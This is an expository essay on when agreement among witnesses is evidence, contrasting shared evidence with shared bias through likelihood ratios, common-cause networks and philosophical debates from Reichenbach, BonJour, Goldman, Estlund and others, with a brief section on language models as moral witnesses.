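# Shared evidence and shared bias as explanations of agreement among witnesses

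## What agreement among witnesses can and cannot show

When several people make the same claim, listeners usually treat the agreement as a reason to believe it. Courts and historians reason this way, and so does anyone who asks a second friend about a restaurant. A witness here is any person or system, including an instrument or a computer program, whose report someone offers in support of a claim. *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research plan from Uppsala University, points out that philosophers have written a great deal about how people should respond to disagreement and much less about agreement. It also observes that the weight of an agreement depends partly on what explains it, and that some explanations give no reason to think the shared belief is true.

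### One fire, three calls

Three people call a fire station within ten minutes to report that the old mill is on fire. Suppose they live on different streets and each called after seeing flames from a window. Now suppose instead that none of them looked, and all three called after hearing the same story in the pub that the mill was burning.

The dispatcher hears the same words either way and could not tell the two situations apart by replaying the recordings. The situations differ in how the callers came to say those words, and therefore in what the callers would have done if the mill had been fine. People at their own windows would mostly have seen nothing and not called, whereas people in the pub would have called anyway, as long as the story was going round.

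The prior probability of a claim is its probability before any reports come in. Suppose the prior probability that the mill is burning tonight is 1 in 100, which is high for a mill but keeps the arithmetic simple. A neighbour who can see the mill has an 80% chance of phoning to report a fire if there is one, and a 10% chance if there is none, because people sometimes mistake bonfires and sunsets for burning buildings. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 80% divided by 10%, or 8.

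Each call multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of 8, one call moves the odds to 8 to 99, or about 7%. A second moves them to 64 to 99, or 39%, and a third to 512 to 99, or 84%.

Multiplying once per caller is valid only if the calls are independent given the fact, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. The neighbours' calls tend to occur together because a fire prompts all of them. But if the mill is burning, the chance of a call from one street is 80% whether or not someone on the next street has called.

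The pub callers fail this condition. Suppose one man looked out of his window, with the same 80% chance of reporting a fire if there was one and 10% chance if there wasn't, and everyone in the pub who heard his report rang. The three calls then happen if and only if he reports a fire, so their joint likelihood ratio is the same as for his report alone, 8. The probability of a fire stays at 7% whether three people ring or thirty. Or suppose nobody looked, and on one night in five the regulars talk about the mill burning, whether or not it is. The calls are then equally likely with or without a fire, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

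In both pub stories the calls have a common cause, which is something that influences two or more reports and so makes them agree more often than they would by chance. The man's report is shared evidence, a common cause that is more likely to favour the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The regulars' habit is shared bias, a common cause that favours the claim equally whether it is true or false.

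Witnesses who share a source can still be good witnesses. Suppose the mill has an automatic alarm that goes off in 95% of fires and on only 1 in 1,000 nights without one, and all three callers simply read its display and ring. The likelihood ratio is now 950 and the probability of a fire about 91%, which is higher than it was with three people watching from three windows. Two of the calls are redundant, but the claim is well supported. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* gives another example of influence that may do no harm, from a line of thought associated with John Stuart Mill. Researchers start out disagreeing, criticise one another openly and end up with the same theory. They have influenced one another, but their convergence may still be a strong reason to accept the theory.

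### Common causes and screening off

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the general idea its standard form in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to his common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both. Once we know whether the earlier event took place, learning that one of the two occurred no longer changes the probability of the other.

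Reichenbach's own example was a touring theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for it. The leading man is seriously ill on 17% of nights, and so is the leading lady. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3% because they eat together and the restaurant serves them tainted food on one night in ten. Tainted food gives each actor an 80% chance of falling ill; on other nights the chance is 10%. If we know only that the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is ill too rises from 17% to 43%. If we already know the food was tainted, his chance is 80%, and learning whether the leading lady is ill does not change it.

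In Reichenbach's term, the food screens off one illness from the other. When neighbours report the fire they see from their own windows, the fire screens off each call from the rest, which means the calls are independent given the fact. When the calls come from the pub, the story screens off the fire from the calls, so a dispatcher who already knows the story is going round learns nothing more about the mill from hearing it repeated.

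The principle has disputed exceptions. Some pairs of particles in quantum physics appear to violate it, and so does a chemical factory imagined by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. The factory's process makes its product 80% of the time, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. Product and pollutant therefore remain correlated even when we know that the process has started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most such cases outside quantum physics as questions about the principle's scope rather than refutations, and the principle is a sound working assumption for callers and pubs.

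A more practical limit is that the principle lets us infer from a pattern of agreement only that some common cause exists. The common cause of the calls could be the fire itself, the alarm or the pub. The principle also doesn't settle what happened on a given night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 88%, but they may instead have fallen ill from separate causes. To identify the common cause, a listener has to trace how the reports arose, usually with a causal diagram.

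### Why agreement alone creates no credibility

Two American philosophers disagreed about whether agreement among truly independent witnesses can build credibility from nothing. If it can, a listener need not know whether any one of the witnesses is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the dispute.

In 1946, C. I. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may count for little, but together they make the story highly probable, because there are so many false stories to choose from that a chance match would be like repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large lot. But Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, while defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they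 fit together and not by any privileged starting points. He argued that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", because enough independent agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even among habitual liars.

On the usual definition of credibility, Lewis was right, and the proof is short. A witness has no individual credibility if the witness's report does not change the probability of the claim, which means the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the witnesses are independent, their ratios multiply, and the product of any number of ones is one. Michael Huemer published the first argument for this in 1997, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gave a more general proof. William Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, illustrates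 the result with a crime that has ten equally likely suspects, one of them named Smith. If twenty witnesses with no individual credibility all accuse Smith, the probability that Smith did it is still 10%.

Most people find this hard to believe because they picture witnesses who are as likely to be honest as not, and such witnesses already have credibility. If Smith is guilty, a witness like this names him half the time. If someone else is guilty, only a liar would name Smith, and a liar has nine wrong names to pick from, so the witness names Smith about one time in eighteen. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. To have no credibility at all, a witness must be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. It is still surprising that so many liars would pick the same name, but it is equally surprising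 that so many unreliable people would all be honest, so their agreement does not change the probability that Smith is guilty.

Roche thinks BonJour used the phrase differently, to mean that a report with no credibility leaves the claim 50% probable, whatever its prior probability. On that reading, BonJour's remark about liars is true. A witness whose accusations are wrong four times in five still raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 20%, and five such witnesses in agreement raise it to about 86%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is the most charitable reading of BonJour, since it is an odd general account of what it means to lack credibility. The disagreement is over what BonJour was claiming, not the mathematics.

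Poston (2021) dissents more thoroughly in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*. He replaces probability with a scoring method by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which favours the set of beliefs that respects the most links between evidence and explanation. "Truthful" and "misleading" score equally for a single witness, but when two witnesses agree and no contact between them was observed, "both truthful and independent" scores highest. Poston objects that the proofs fix each witness's credibility in advance, whereas a surprising agreement should change a listener's mind about how credible the witnesses are.

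It ought to, but probability theory already allows for that. Olsson argued, in a passage that Roche quotes, that a witness who might be reliable has some credibility from the start whenever there are several ways to be wrong. A tie between "truthful" and "misleading" still has an effect, since in the crime story it raises Smith's probability from 10% to 50%. Poston himself accepts that if two witnesses each flip a coin to decide what to report, their agreement is worth nothing as evidence.

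Lewis's marbles example also assumes that false witnesses would give different answers. Roche notes in passing that if every liar had a strong motive to accuse Smith and none to accuse anyone else, their agreement would be no surprise, even if they never spoke to each other. Suppose half the witnesses are honest and the other half would name Smith whatever happened. Each accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 9, and three of them raise the probability of Smith's guilt to 47% instead of 99%. Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. There is only one wrong answer, so mistaken witnesses agree without coordinating, and a witness who is right half the time has no credibility. People often put moral questions in this form.

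### Moral claims, and language models as witnesses

Anyone who doubts the callers can go to the mill and look, but there is no similar way to check that slavery is wrong, and philosophers disagree about what there would be to check. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, so that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Anti-realists deny this. Some hold that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe facts. Others hold that moral sentences are claims about facts, but that none of them is true. Still others hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people or societies value.

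Whether moral realism is true affects what moral agreement could be evidence of. A realist can at least make sense of the comparison behind the likelihood ratio, between how likely these judgments would be if the claim were true and how likely they would be if it were false. If moral sentences only express attitudes, there is no independent fact for the judgments to depend on, and agreement can show at most what people value or would come to value on reflection.

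Language models are a new kind of moral witness. A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. It acquires this ability in pretraining, when the developer runs a very large body of text, much of it written by people, through the program and automatically adjusts its billions of internal numbers whenever its predictions are wrong. In post-training, the developer adjusts the numbers again, using example answers, ratings of the model's own answers and sometimes written principles, until the program responds to questions the way the developer wants. The finished model has never made a promise or had one broken to it, but it will answer when asked whether it is wrong to break a promise for convenience, and both stages of training shape that answer.

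Suppose five models from five developers all answer that it is wrong. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the models' agreement supports the moral claim more than one model's answer would. The second is whether the claim has support from the human moral text the models learned from, meaning written moral judgments, arguments, stories and reports of experience.

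In the example of the callers, three people who read the alarm display provide no more evidence than one, and the same is true of three who repeat the regulars' talk. Yet the probability of a fire is 91% with the alarm and 1% with the talk. Likewise, models whose agreement adds no evidence could be passing on excellent evidence or an old prejudice. Independence among the models would not settle whether they are right either. Five models that made quite separate mistakes in reading the same books could correct one another and converge on an accurate account of what people wrote, but what people wrote could still be wrong.

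## Mapping what caused the agreement

Suppose two doctors give a patient the same diagnosis. They may have relied on the same blood test or picked up the same diagnostic habits by training together, or one may have phoned the other before the appointment. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, use a similar example to show that quite different arrangements can produce the same correlation between reports. Changes in procedure would affect these arrangements differently. Repeating the blood test could expose a faulty result but would not correct a bad habit from medical school. Asking the doctors to write down their diagnoses before speaking to each other would remove the influence of the phone call, but not that of the shared test or training.

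A causal network is a diagram of the fact in question, the reports, and anything else that influenced the reports, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. If the doctors shared a blood test, one arrow runs from the disease to the test result and two more run from the result to the diagnoses. Their shared training has arrows to both diagnoses but none coming from the disease, and a phone call is an arrow from one diagnosis to the other. A private influence, such as one doctor's bad night's sleep, has an arrow to only one diagnosis. The arrows may not form a loop, so if the doctors influenced each other during the call, the diagram needs separate entries for each doctor's opinion before and after it.

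### Four kinds of independence

Whether witnesses are independent depends on what we already know. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) distinguishes four conditions, which differ in what we take as known before considering whether learning one report would change the probability of another. The third column below assumes that no report influences another.

| Condition | What we take as known | Network that secures it |
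|---|---|---|
| Unconditional independence | Nothing | The reports have no common cause |
| Independence given the fact | The fact | The fact is the only common cause |
| Independence given the common causes | Everything that influences two or more reports | Any network |
| Independence given the problem | The common causes and the fact | Any network in which the fact does not result jointly from different reports or their private causes |

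Competent witnesses almost always fail the unconditional test. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so another competent juror is more likely to think so too.

The neighbours at their windows gave reports that were independent given the fact. This independence is also the usual assumption behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided each member is right more often than wrong. The assumption is demanding. It holds if the fact is the only thing that influences more than one report. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who view the defendant more kindly when the sun is shining. Even if we already know he is innocent, hearing one juror say "innocent" makes it more likely that the day is sunny, and so more likely that the next juror will say the same.

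Fingerprints also destroy independence given the fact. The jurors did not see the crime, but it left prints that influenced all of them. Suppose we know that the defendant is guilty but not whether the police found clear prints. One juror's vote to convict makes it more likely that they did, which makes a second vote to convict more likely. Yet the fingerprints, unlike sunshine, are a reason to trust the jury. A listener who learns only that witnesses are not independent in this sense therefore cannot yet tell whether they share evidence or a bias.

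If we also know the weather and the fingerprints, the remaining dependence between the reports disappears. Reports are independent given their common causes whenever none of them influences another. The proof assumes that once we know the direct causes of something, we can learn more about it only from its effects, which is a general form of Reichenbach's principle.

But knowing the common causes may not tell us the fact. Suppose the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide before the victim died. The purchase made the poisoning easier and influenced the jurors, so it is a cause of both the murder and the verdicts. The murder itself had no effect on what the jurors think. Given the purchase, their opinions are independent, but we still don't know whether there was a murder, so we can't say how likely they are to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore take the fact as known too,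 along with the common causes. They call the two together the "problem" that the group faces, which gives the fourth condition its name.

Adding the fact can create a dependence. In another of their examples, two suspects will hold a secret meeting if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each suspect, and the agents can't communicate. If the suspects' movements are otherwise unrelated, the agents' predictions have no common cause and are unconditionally independent, which is rare among competent witnesses. But if we know that the meeting did not happen and learn that the first agent predicted it would, then the first suspect must have gone out. The second must therefore have stayed at home, and the second agent probably predicted no meeting. The same problem arises when predictions cause what they predict, as when a bank run happens because enough people expect one.

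None of the four conditions guarantees that the witnesses are right. If a pregnant woman's test comes back negative, doctors who each consider the result separately can be independent given the problem, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Adding more doctors would only make it more likely that the majority is wrong. The group's accuracy is therefore limited by how often the shared evidence is misleading.

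### Separate access and dependence on the fact

The contrast between witnesses who saw an event and people who repeat a rumour combines two questions. The first is whether they had separate access to the fact or all relied on one channel, meaning whatever brought the claim to them. The second is whether the channel varies with the fact, so that it would probably have carried a different message if the claim had been false. People who see an event through different windows have both separate access and channels that vary with the fact, while people who repeat a baseless rumour have neither, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference matters.

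When witnesses see an event separately, each one's account depends on what happened, and one witness's mistake doesn't make another more likely to make it. When they all read one good record, their accounts still depend on what happened, but an error in the record will reach all of them. Pilditch and colleagues give a numerical example of the difference. Suppose you think there is an even chance of a storm tomorrow, and forecasts are right 80% of the time. Your friend Alex, who has an 80% chance of relaying a forecast correctly, says there will be a storm, which raises the probability to 68%. Your equally reliable friend Jessie then says the same. The probability rises to 82% if she heard a different forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one.

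Jessie's report still adds some evidence even if Jessie and Alex heard the same radio forecast, because Alex might have misheard it. But if a hundred friends had all heard that broadcast and reported a storm, the probability of a storm would not exceed 80%, because that is how often the forecast is right. Having more people report what a source said guards against misreadings, but not against errors in the source.

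A rumour that began with an eyewitness is also a single channel that varies with the fact, but by the time it reaches the listener it may vary much less than a good record does. The man at his window reported a fire at the mill on 80% of nights with a fire and 10% of nights without one, a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose people at the pub also invent the same story on one night in five, whatever he says. The story then goes round on 84% of nights with a fire and 28% of nights without one, so the likelihood ratio falls to 3. If they invent it on half of all nights, the ratio is about 1.6. A caller who repeats the story may not know how often people at the pub invent one.

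A shared prejudice is a single channel that does not vary with the fact, like the pub regulars' habit of talking about the mill. Witnesses may also have separate sources that are all worthless, as when each tosses a coin. Any agreement between them is then a coincidence with no common cause.

A channel can vary with a fact that did not cause it. Buying cyanide comes before a poisoning, and air pressure drops before a storm arrives. Three people who predict a storm after reading the same barometer share evidence, although the storm has had no effect on the barometer. Testing for shared evidence by checking whether the fact caused the witnesses' beliefs would therefore wrongly dismiss the cyanide purchase and the barometer reading.

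Networks have practical limits. Suppose we hear only from Danny, who has talked to both Alex and Jessie. Ideally he would be less confident if they had heard the same forecast, but he may not know that they had. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the probability that Danny will predict a storm after hearing each combination of reports has to be supplied as an input. The network can't be used to derive what he should have concluded. With the numbers they choose, his prediction supports the storm equally strongly whether or not his friends shared a forecast. But if he predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would carry exactly the same information as hearing both of them predict one, and would be stronger evidence if the forecasts were separate. The broader difficulty remains, because most people hear most things secondhand.

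### Stereotypes with some truth in them

Suppose people in some market towns say that tanners give short weight. In towns where tanners really do cheat more than other traders, the saying catches on 60% of the time. In towns where they don't, it catches on 40% of the time, because tanneries stink and people look down on tanners. The saying therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A visitor who starts with even odds and hears the saying should conclude that there is a 60% chance the town's tanners cheat more than other traders.

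By the definitions used so far, this is shared evidence, because the saying is more common where it is true. But it is very weak evidence, and the townspeople all got it from one another, so the visitor should stay at 60% even after hearing it from a hundred of them. A stereotype with some truth in it is dangerous because each repetition feels like a little more confirmation, so people count it many times. The small amount of truth also makes it hard to dismiss the whole thing.

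The boundary between shared evidence and shared bias is a likelihood ratio of 1, but a ratio of 1.01 is no more useful in practice than a ratio of 1, so the size of the ratio is more informative than the label. The ratio can also fall below 1. If honest tanners grew richer than cheating ones and attracted more envy, the saying would be more common in towns where it was false, and hearing it should make the visitor think better of the tanners.

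The ratio also depends on which claim the listener has in mind. Suppose several townspeople say that a particular tanner cheated a customer on Tuesday, but only because of what everyone thinks about tanners. A visitor who already knew how often the town's tanners cheat would learn nothing about Tuesday from them, because they would have said the same if he hadn't cheated anyone that day. So a common cause that provides weak evidence about a group can be purely a source of bias about one of its members.

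### Followers who check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject should choose between experts who disagree, and whether counting the other experts on each side helps. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is further evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. These followers agree either way, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

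A follower who adopts only 80% of a guru's opinions, or 40%, still adds no evidence if he is as likely to adopt the guru's false opinions as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". He suggests two ways in which a second expert could do better. The expert might reach the conclusion independently of the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the expert might listen to the first one's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

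Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that non-independent opinions can add evidence. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, and thinks the point has consequences for rumours. This has some merit even on Goldman's own terms. People sometimes refuse to pass on a story because it sounds absurd, so a rumour that many people have repeated may have passed a test, provided they could tell a likely story from an unlikely one.

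The philosopher Jennifer Lackey took a similar position in 2013. She distinguishes followers who simply parrot a source from those who rely on it autonomously, meaning that they assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. She argues that autonomous followers add support. Those who parrot the source add none, but she thinks their irrationality explains this, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

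*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) tests its argument with the example of a logic exam. You want to cheat and can see that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given the other. All three are normally good at logic, but Chad copied Beth. If he copied blindly, you effectively have one answer on each side. Suppose instead that he checked her working, with a 50% chance of correcting any mistake and no chance of spoiling a correct answer. Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. Chad's agreement raises this to 91%. If he had worked separately and was as good as Beth, it would have risen to 96%.

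Chad's check matters because it might have led him to disagree. If we know that he looks over the answers he steals but never changes one, his agreement adds no evidence, however conscientious he feels. Barnett gives a similar answer to another of Lackey's cases, in which Chad checks only that Beth is generally good at logic and then copies her. We can infer from his copying that she passed his check, but if we already knew that, we would have just as much reason to trust her answer if Chad had missed the exam.

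These cases count against the view that any influence of one witness on another makes the second's testimony worthless. They are consistent with Goldman's condition, because a follower who checks well is more likely to agree with a leader who is right than with one who is wrong.

### Talking and deferring

If any influence between witnesses destroyed their independence, every discussion would destroy it. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) quotes a brief remark in which John Rawls said something close to this about voters. Jeremy Waldron instead distinguished communicating from deferring. On his view, voters can influence one another as much as they like, and lose their independence only if one picks an option just because another did.

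Estlund argues that voters can defer to an opinion leader and still be independent of each other. In his example, a leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time and each agree with the leader 60% of the time, which is slightly more often than if they ignored the leader. Both voters are right 36% of the time, which is 60% of 60%, so one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that the other is.

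The example proves that such a case is possible, but two effects have to cancel exactly, and real followers would need some luck to achieve this. On Estlund's figures, whenever the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, they are both right less often than expected by chance.

Estlund then shows that ordinary deference does worse. Suppose a newspaper is right 70% of the time and a reader follows its advice 70% of the time, choosing when to follow it no better than at random. The reader will be right only 58% of the time, and two such readers will tend to be wrong together. To defer this often and still be independent of each other, each must be right at least 70% of the time, which requires some skill at noticing when the newspaper is likely to be wrong. Estlund calls this adding some wisdom to the leader's. *Are good leaders truly good?*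 (2023) is less hopeful and argues that a reliable leader can correlate voters' beliefs in a way that makes Condorcet's theorem fail.

Independence in Estlund's sense also doesn't guarantee that a second voter tells a listener anything new. Two voters who always follow an infallible leader count as independent on his definition, because each is certain to be right whatever the other does. But a listener who knew all this and had heard from one voter would learn nothing from the other.

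### Reasoning alike without contact

Barnett describes people who can tell the sex of a chicken from its appearance. Dawn judges by how the bird moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. A chicken walks by, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. You know all this but can't use either method yourself. Barnett says you should think the two possibilities equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the method alone and has never met the others.

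Waldron's distinction can't explain this, since nobody deferred to anybody. Lackey's can't either, since each of the millions may be a careful and rational observer. Goldman's suggestion about separate routes also fails, because each person reached the conclusion without going through anyone else. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) separates two meanings of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. The millions each decided for themselves, but they did so from the same perspective.

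Goldman's formal condition gives the right answer even though his description of separate routes does not. Once one person has said "male" because of the strut, the rest will say "male" whether the bird is male or female, so their answers add no evidence. Estlund also allows for this, citing voters who "always reason alike" as an example of people whose chances of being right are correlated.

On Barnett's own account, a second opinion depends completely on a first if, before hearing either, a person who knew how the witnesses worked could be certain that the second would follow given the first. The opinions of the strut-watchers and of a blind copier fit this description, but Barnett recognises that other worthless opinions don't. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, and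 he is right more often than not, but once we know Beth's answer, we learn only about the die from his. Barnett treats this as a mixture of dependence and unreliability. Goldman's condition covers it directly, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

Barnett's approach is more useful for showing that independence is not always best. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but have complementary strengths, so that they never make the same mistake. They agree two times in three, less often than independent students of the same ability would, but they are always right when they agree.

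The account also makes dependence relative to what the listener knows. Someone who had no idea that the millions were all watching the strut might reasonably find their agreement overwhelming. This is sensible as a description of the listener, but it means the same million judgments can be worth a great deal to that person and no more than a single judgment to someone better informed, until the first person learns how the judgments came about. Predictability also doesn't show whether the claim is true. If the millions had instead called every chicken male on Tuesdays, their agreement would have been just as predictable.

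The chicken case does not undermine Goldman's comparison between how likely the next witness is to agree if the claim is true and how likely if it is false, given what earlier witnesses have said. The causal network helps to explain where those probabilities come from. The people who watched the strut had no contact with one another, but the strut was a common cause of their agreement. Like the fingerprint evidence, it carries the same weight however many people look at it.

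A common cause can also lie inside the witnesses. People who have never met agree that the moon is bigger near the horizon than overhead, though photographs show it at almost the same size in both positions. In the network for this case, arrows run from the visual system that people share to every report, and no arrow runs from the size of the moon to that system. Nobody passed this shared bias on to anyone else, so asking the witnesses whom they had been talking to would not uncover it.

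## Calculating what the agreement is worth

Suppose several villagers say that the ferry ran on one stormy day last winter. Before asking them, we thought it equally likely that the ferry had run or not. Each villager is right 80% of the time about whatever he or she observed, whether the true answer is yes or no. The value of their agreement depends on what they observed.

### The same witnesses in three networks

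Suppose first that each villager looked at the river separately. Each has an 80% chance of saying the ferry ran if it did, and a 20% chance if it didn't, so one such report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The reports are independent given whether the ferry ran, so their ratios multiply, and n such reports have a joint ratio of 4ⁿ. Three reports have a joint ratio of 64, which raises the probability that the ferry ran from 50% to 98.5%.

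Now suppose that nobody looked at the river. All the villagers consulted the ferryman's logbook, which is right 90% of the time, and each remembers the entry correctly 80% of the time. If the ferry ran, all n villagers could come to say so in two ways. The entry may be right and everyone may remember it correctly, or the entry may be wrong and everyone may misremember it. If the ferry didn't run, the same two routes exist, but now the entry has to be wrong in the first and right in the second. This gives:

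- Probability that all say yes if the ferry ran: 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ
- Probability that all say yes if it didn't: 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ

Dividing the first line by the second and simplifying gives a likelihood ratio of (9 × 4ⁿ + 1) ÷ (4ⁿ + 9). As n grows, the constant terms become negligible and the ratio approaches 9, which is what we would get by reading the logbook ourselves. The probability that the ferry ran therefore never exceeds 90%.

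In the third network, the villagers all heard the same rumour. Half the time the rumour is that the ferry ran, whether or not it did, and each villager remembers the rumour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that all n villagers say yes is therefore 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ whether or not the ferry ran, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of villagers. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each network and the resulting probability that the ferry ran.

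| Villagers who all say yes | Each saw the river | All read the logbook | All heard the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (80%) | 2.8 (74%) | 1 (50%) |
| 2 | 16 (94%) | 5.8 (85%) | 1 (50%) |
| 3 | 64 (98.5%) | 7.9 (89%) | 1 (50%) |
| 10 | about 1 million (over 99.99%) | 9.0 (90%) | 1 (50%) |

A single formula covers all three columns. If r is how often the shared source is right, the ratio is (r × 4ⁿ + 1 − r) ÷ ((1 − r) × 4ⁿ + r). Looking at the river is like reading a logbook that is never wrong, so r is 1 and the ratio is 4ⁿ. When r is 0.5, the ratio is 1. When r is 0.8, the ratios correspond to the 68% and 76% in the earlier example of Alex and Jessie's shared weather forecast. With a logbook that is right 99% of the time, the ceiling rises to 99, but three villagers with imperfect memories reach only 39, compared with 64 at the river. The mill alarm did better than three windows because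 the callers read its display without error.

The villagers agree equally often in all three networks. Two villagers both say yes 34% of the time, whether they watch the river, read the logbook or listen to rumours, and every other pattern of answers is also as common in one network as in the others. Someone who had years of the villagers' answers, but no other way to find out when the ferry ran, could not tell which network produced them.

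### When the network is uncertain

Listeners are seldom sure which network they are in. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each villager saw the river and a 50% chance that they are all repeating one rumour. As before, half the time the rumour is that the ferry ran, but this time the villagers repeat it without mistakes. The probability that all n say yes is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ if the ferry ran and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ if it didn't.

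| Villagers who all say yes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the ferry ran | Probability that it is a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.99 | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 62% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 55% | 90% |

The second villager's yes makes the claim slightly more likely, but each further yes makes it less likely. People who look for themselves make separate mistakes, so even if the ferry ran, ten of them would all say so only 11% of the time, while people repeating a rumour always agree. By the tenth yes, a rumour explains the agreement so much better that how well the villagers see hardly matters.

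If nine villagers say yes and one says no, they can't all be repeating the same rumour, so each must have seen the river. The no cancels one yes, and the remaining eight give a ratio of 4⁸, or 65,536. The ratio is this high only because the calculation assumes that villagers repeat rumours perfectly. If each villager garbles a rumour 1% of the time, the ratio for nine against one drops to about 7, which is still much higher than the 1.2 for ten yeses out of ten.

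A smaller chance of rumour has a similar effect on larger groups. If there is only a 1% chance that the villagers are repeating a rumour, the ratio rises to 62 for four villagers, then falls to 22 for ten and 3.3 for twenty.

Unanimity is suspicious only if honest witnesses would probably have disagreed, so it is no cause for concern when ten people give the same directions to the post office. If the villagers were right 99% of the time, we would expect ten of them to agree. Even with a 50% chance of a rumour, their agreement would be 2.8 times as likely if their claim were true as if it were false.

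We also can't tell from unanimity alone what kind of source the witnesses share. Suppose the villagers either watched the river or copied the logbook without mistakes, again with a 50% chance of each. The ratio rises to 13 for three villagers and then falls, but only towards 9, the ratio for the logbook alone. As more people agree, it becomes more likely that something other than the river made them agree, and the value of their agreement depends more on how reliable that other influence is.

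### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) reports this rise and fall in several settings and attributes it to a "hidden failure state", a rare condition in which every measurement goes wrong in the same way. The simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay, unlike Italian clay, contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But the makers of 1% of pots added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test on the pot is positive, the probability that it is British peaks at about 95% after five tests and then falls back towards 50%.

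They then apply the same model to police line-ups. In an experiment with staged crimes, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the perpetrator. When the perpetrator was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway. If those choices were random, an innocent suspect in a line-up of six would be identified about 13% of the time. They assume that in a biased line-up, where the suspect might look conspicuous or the staff might drop hints, 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three unanimous identifications. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the likelihood ratio is about 58 after three identifications and 376 after five, but only 42 after ten.

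The model treats each line-up as either entirely fair or heavily biased against the suspect for every witness. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others, in which case unanimity would give less reason to suspect bias. They also suspect that bias rates below 1% are too optimistic, and a higher rate would give more reason to suspect it.

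They suggest that their analysis makes sense of an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty. Using estimates from research on juries, they assume that each judge normally convicts 75% of the guilty and 14% of the innocent, but that a judge in biased proceedings convicts 95% of defendants, guilty or not. If 1% of trials are biased, 23 votes to convict raise the probability of guilt from 50% to only 59%. This shows that the rule could have been sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted it because of hidden bias. The passage of the Talmud they quote gives a different reason, that the court had to wait until the next day before passing sentence, in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

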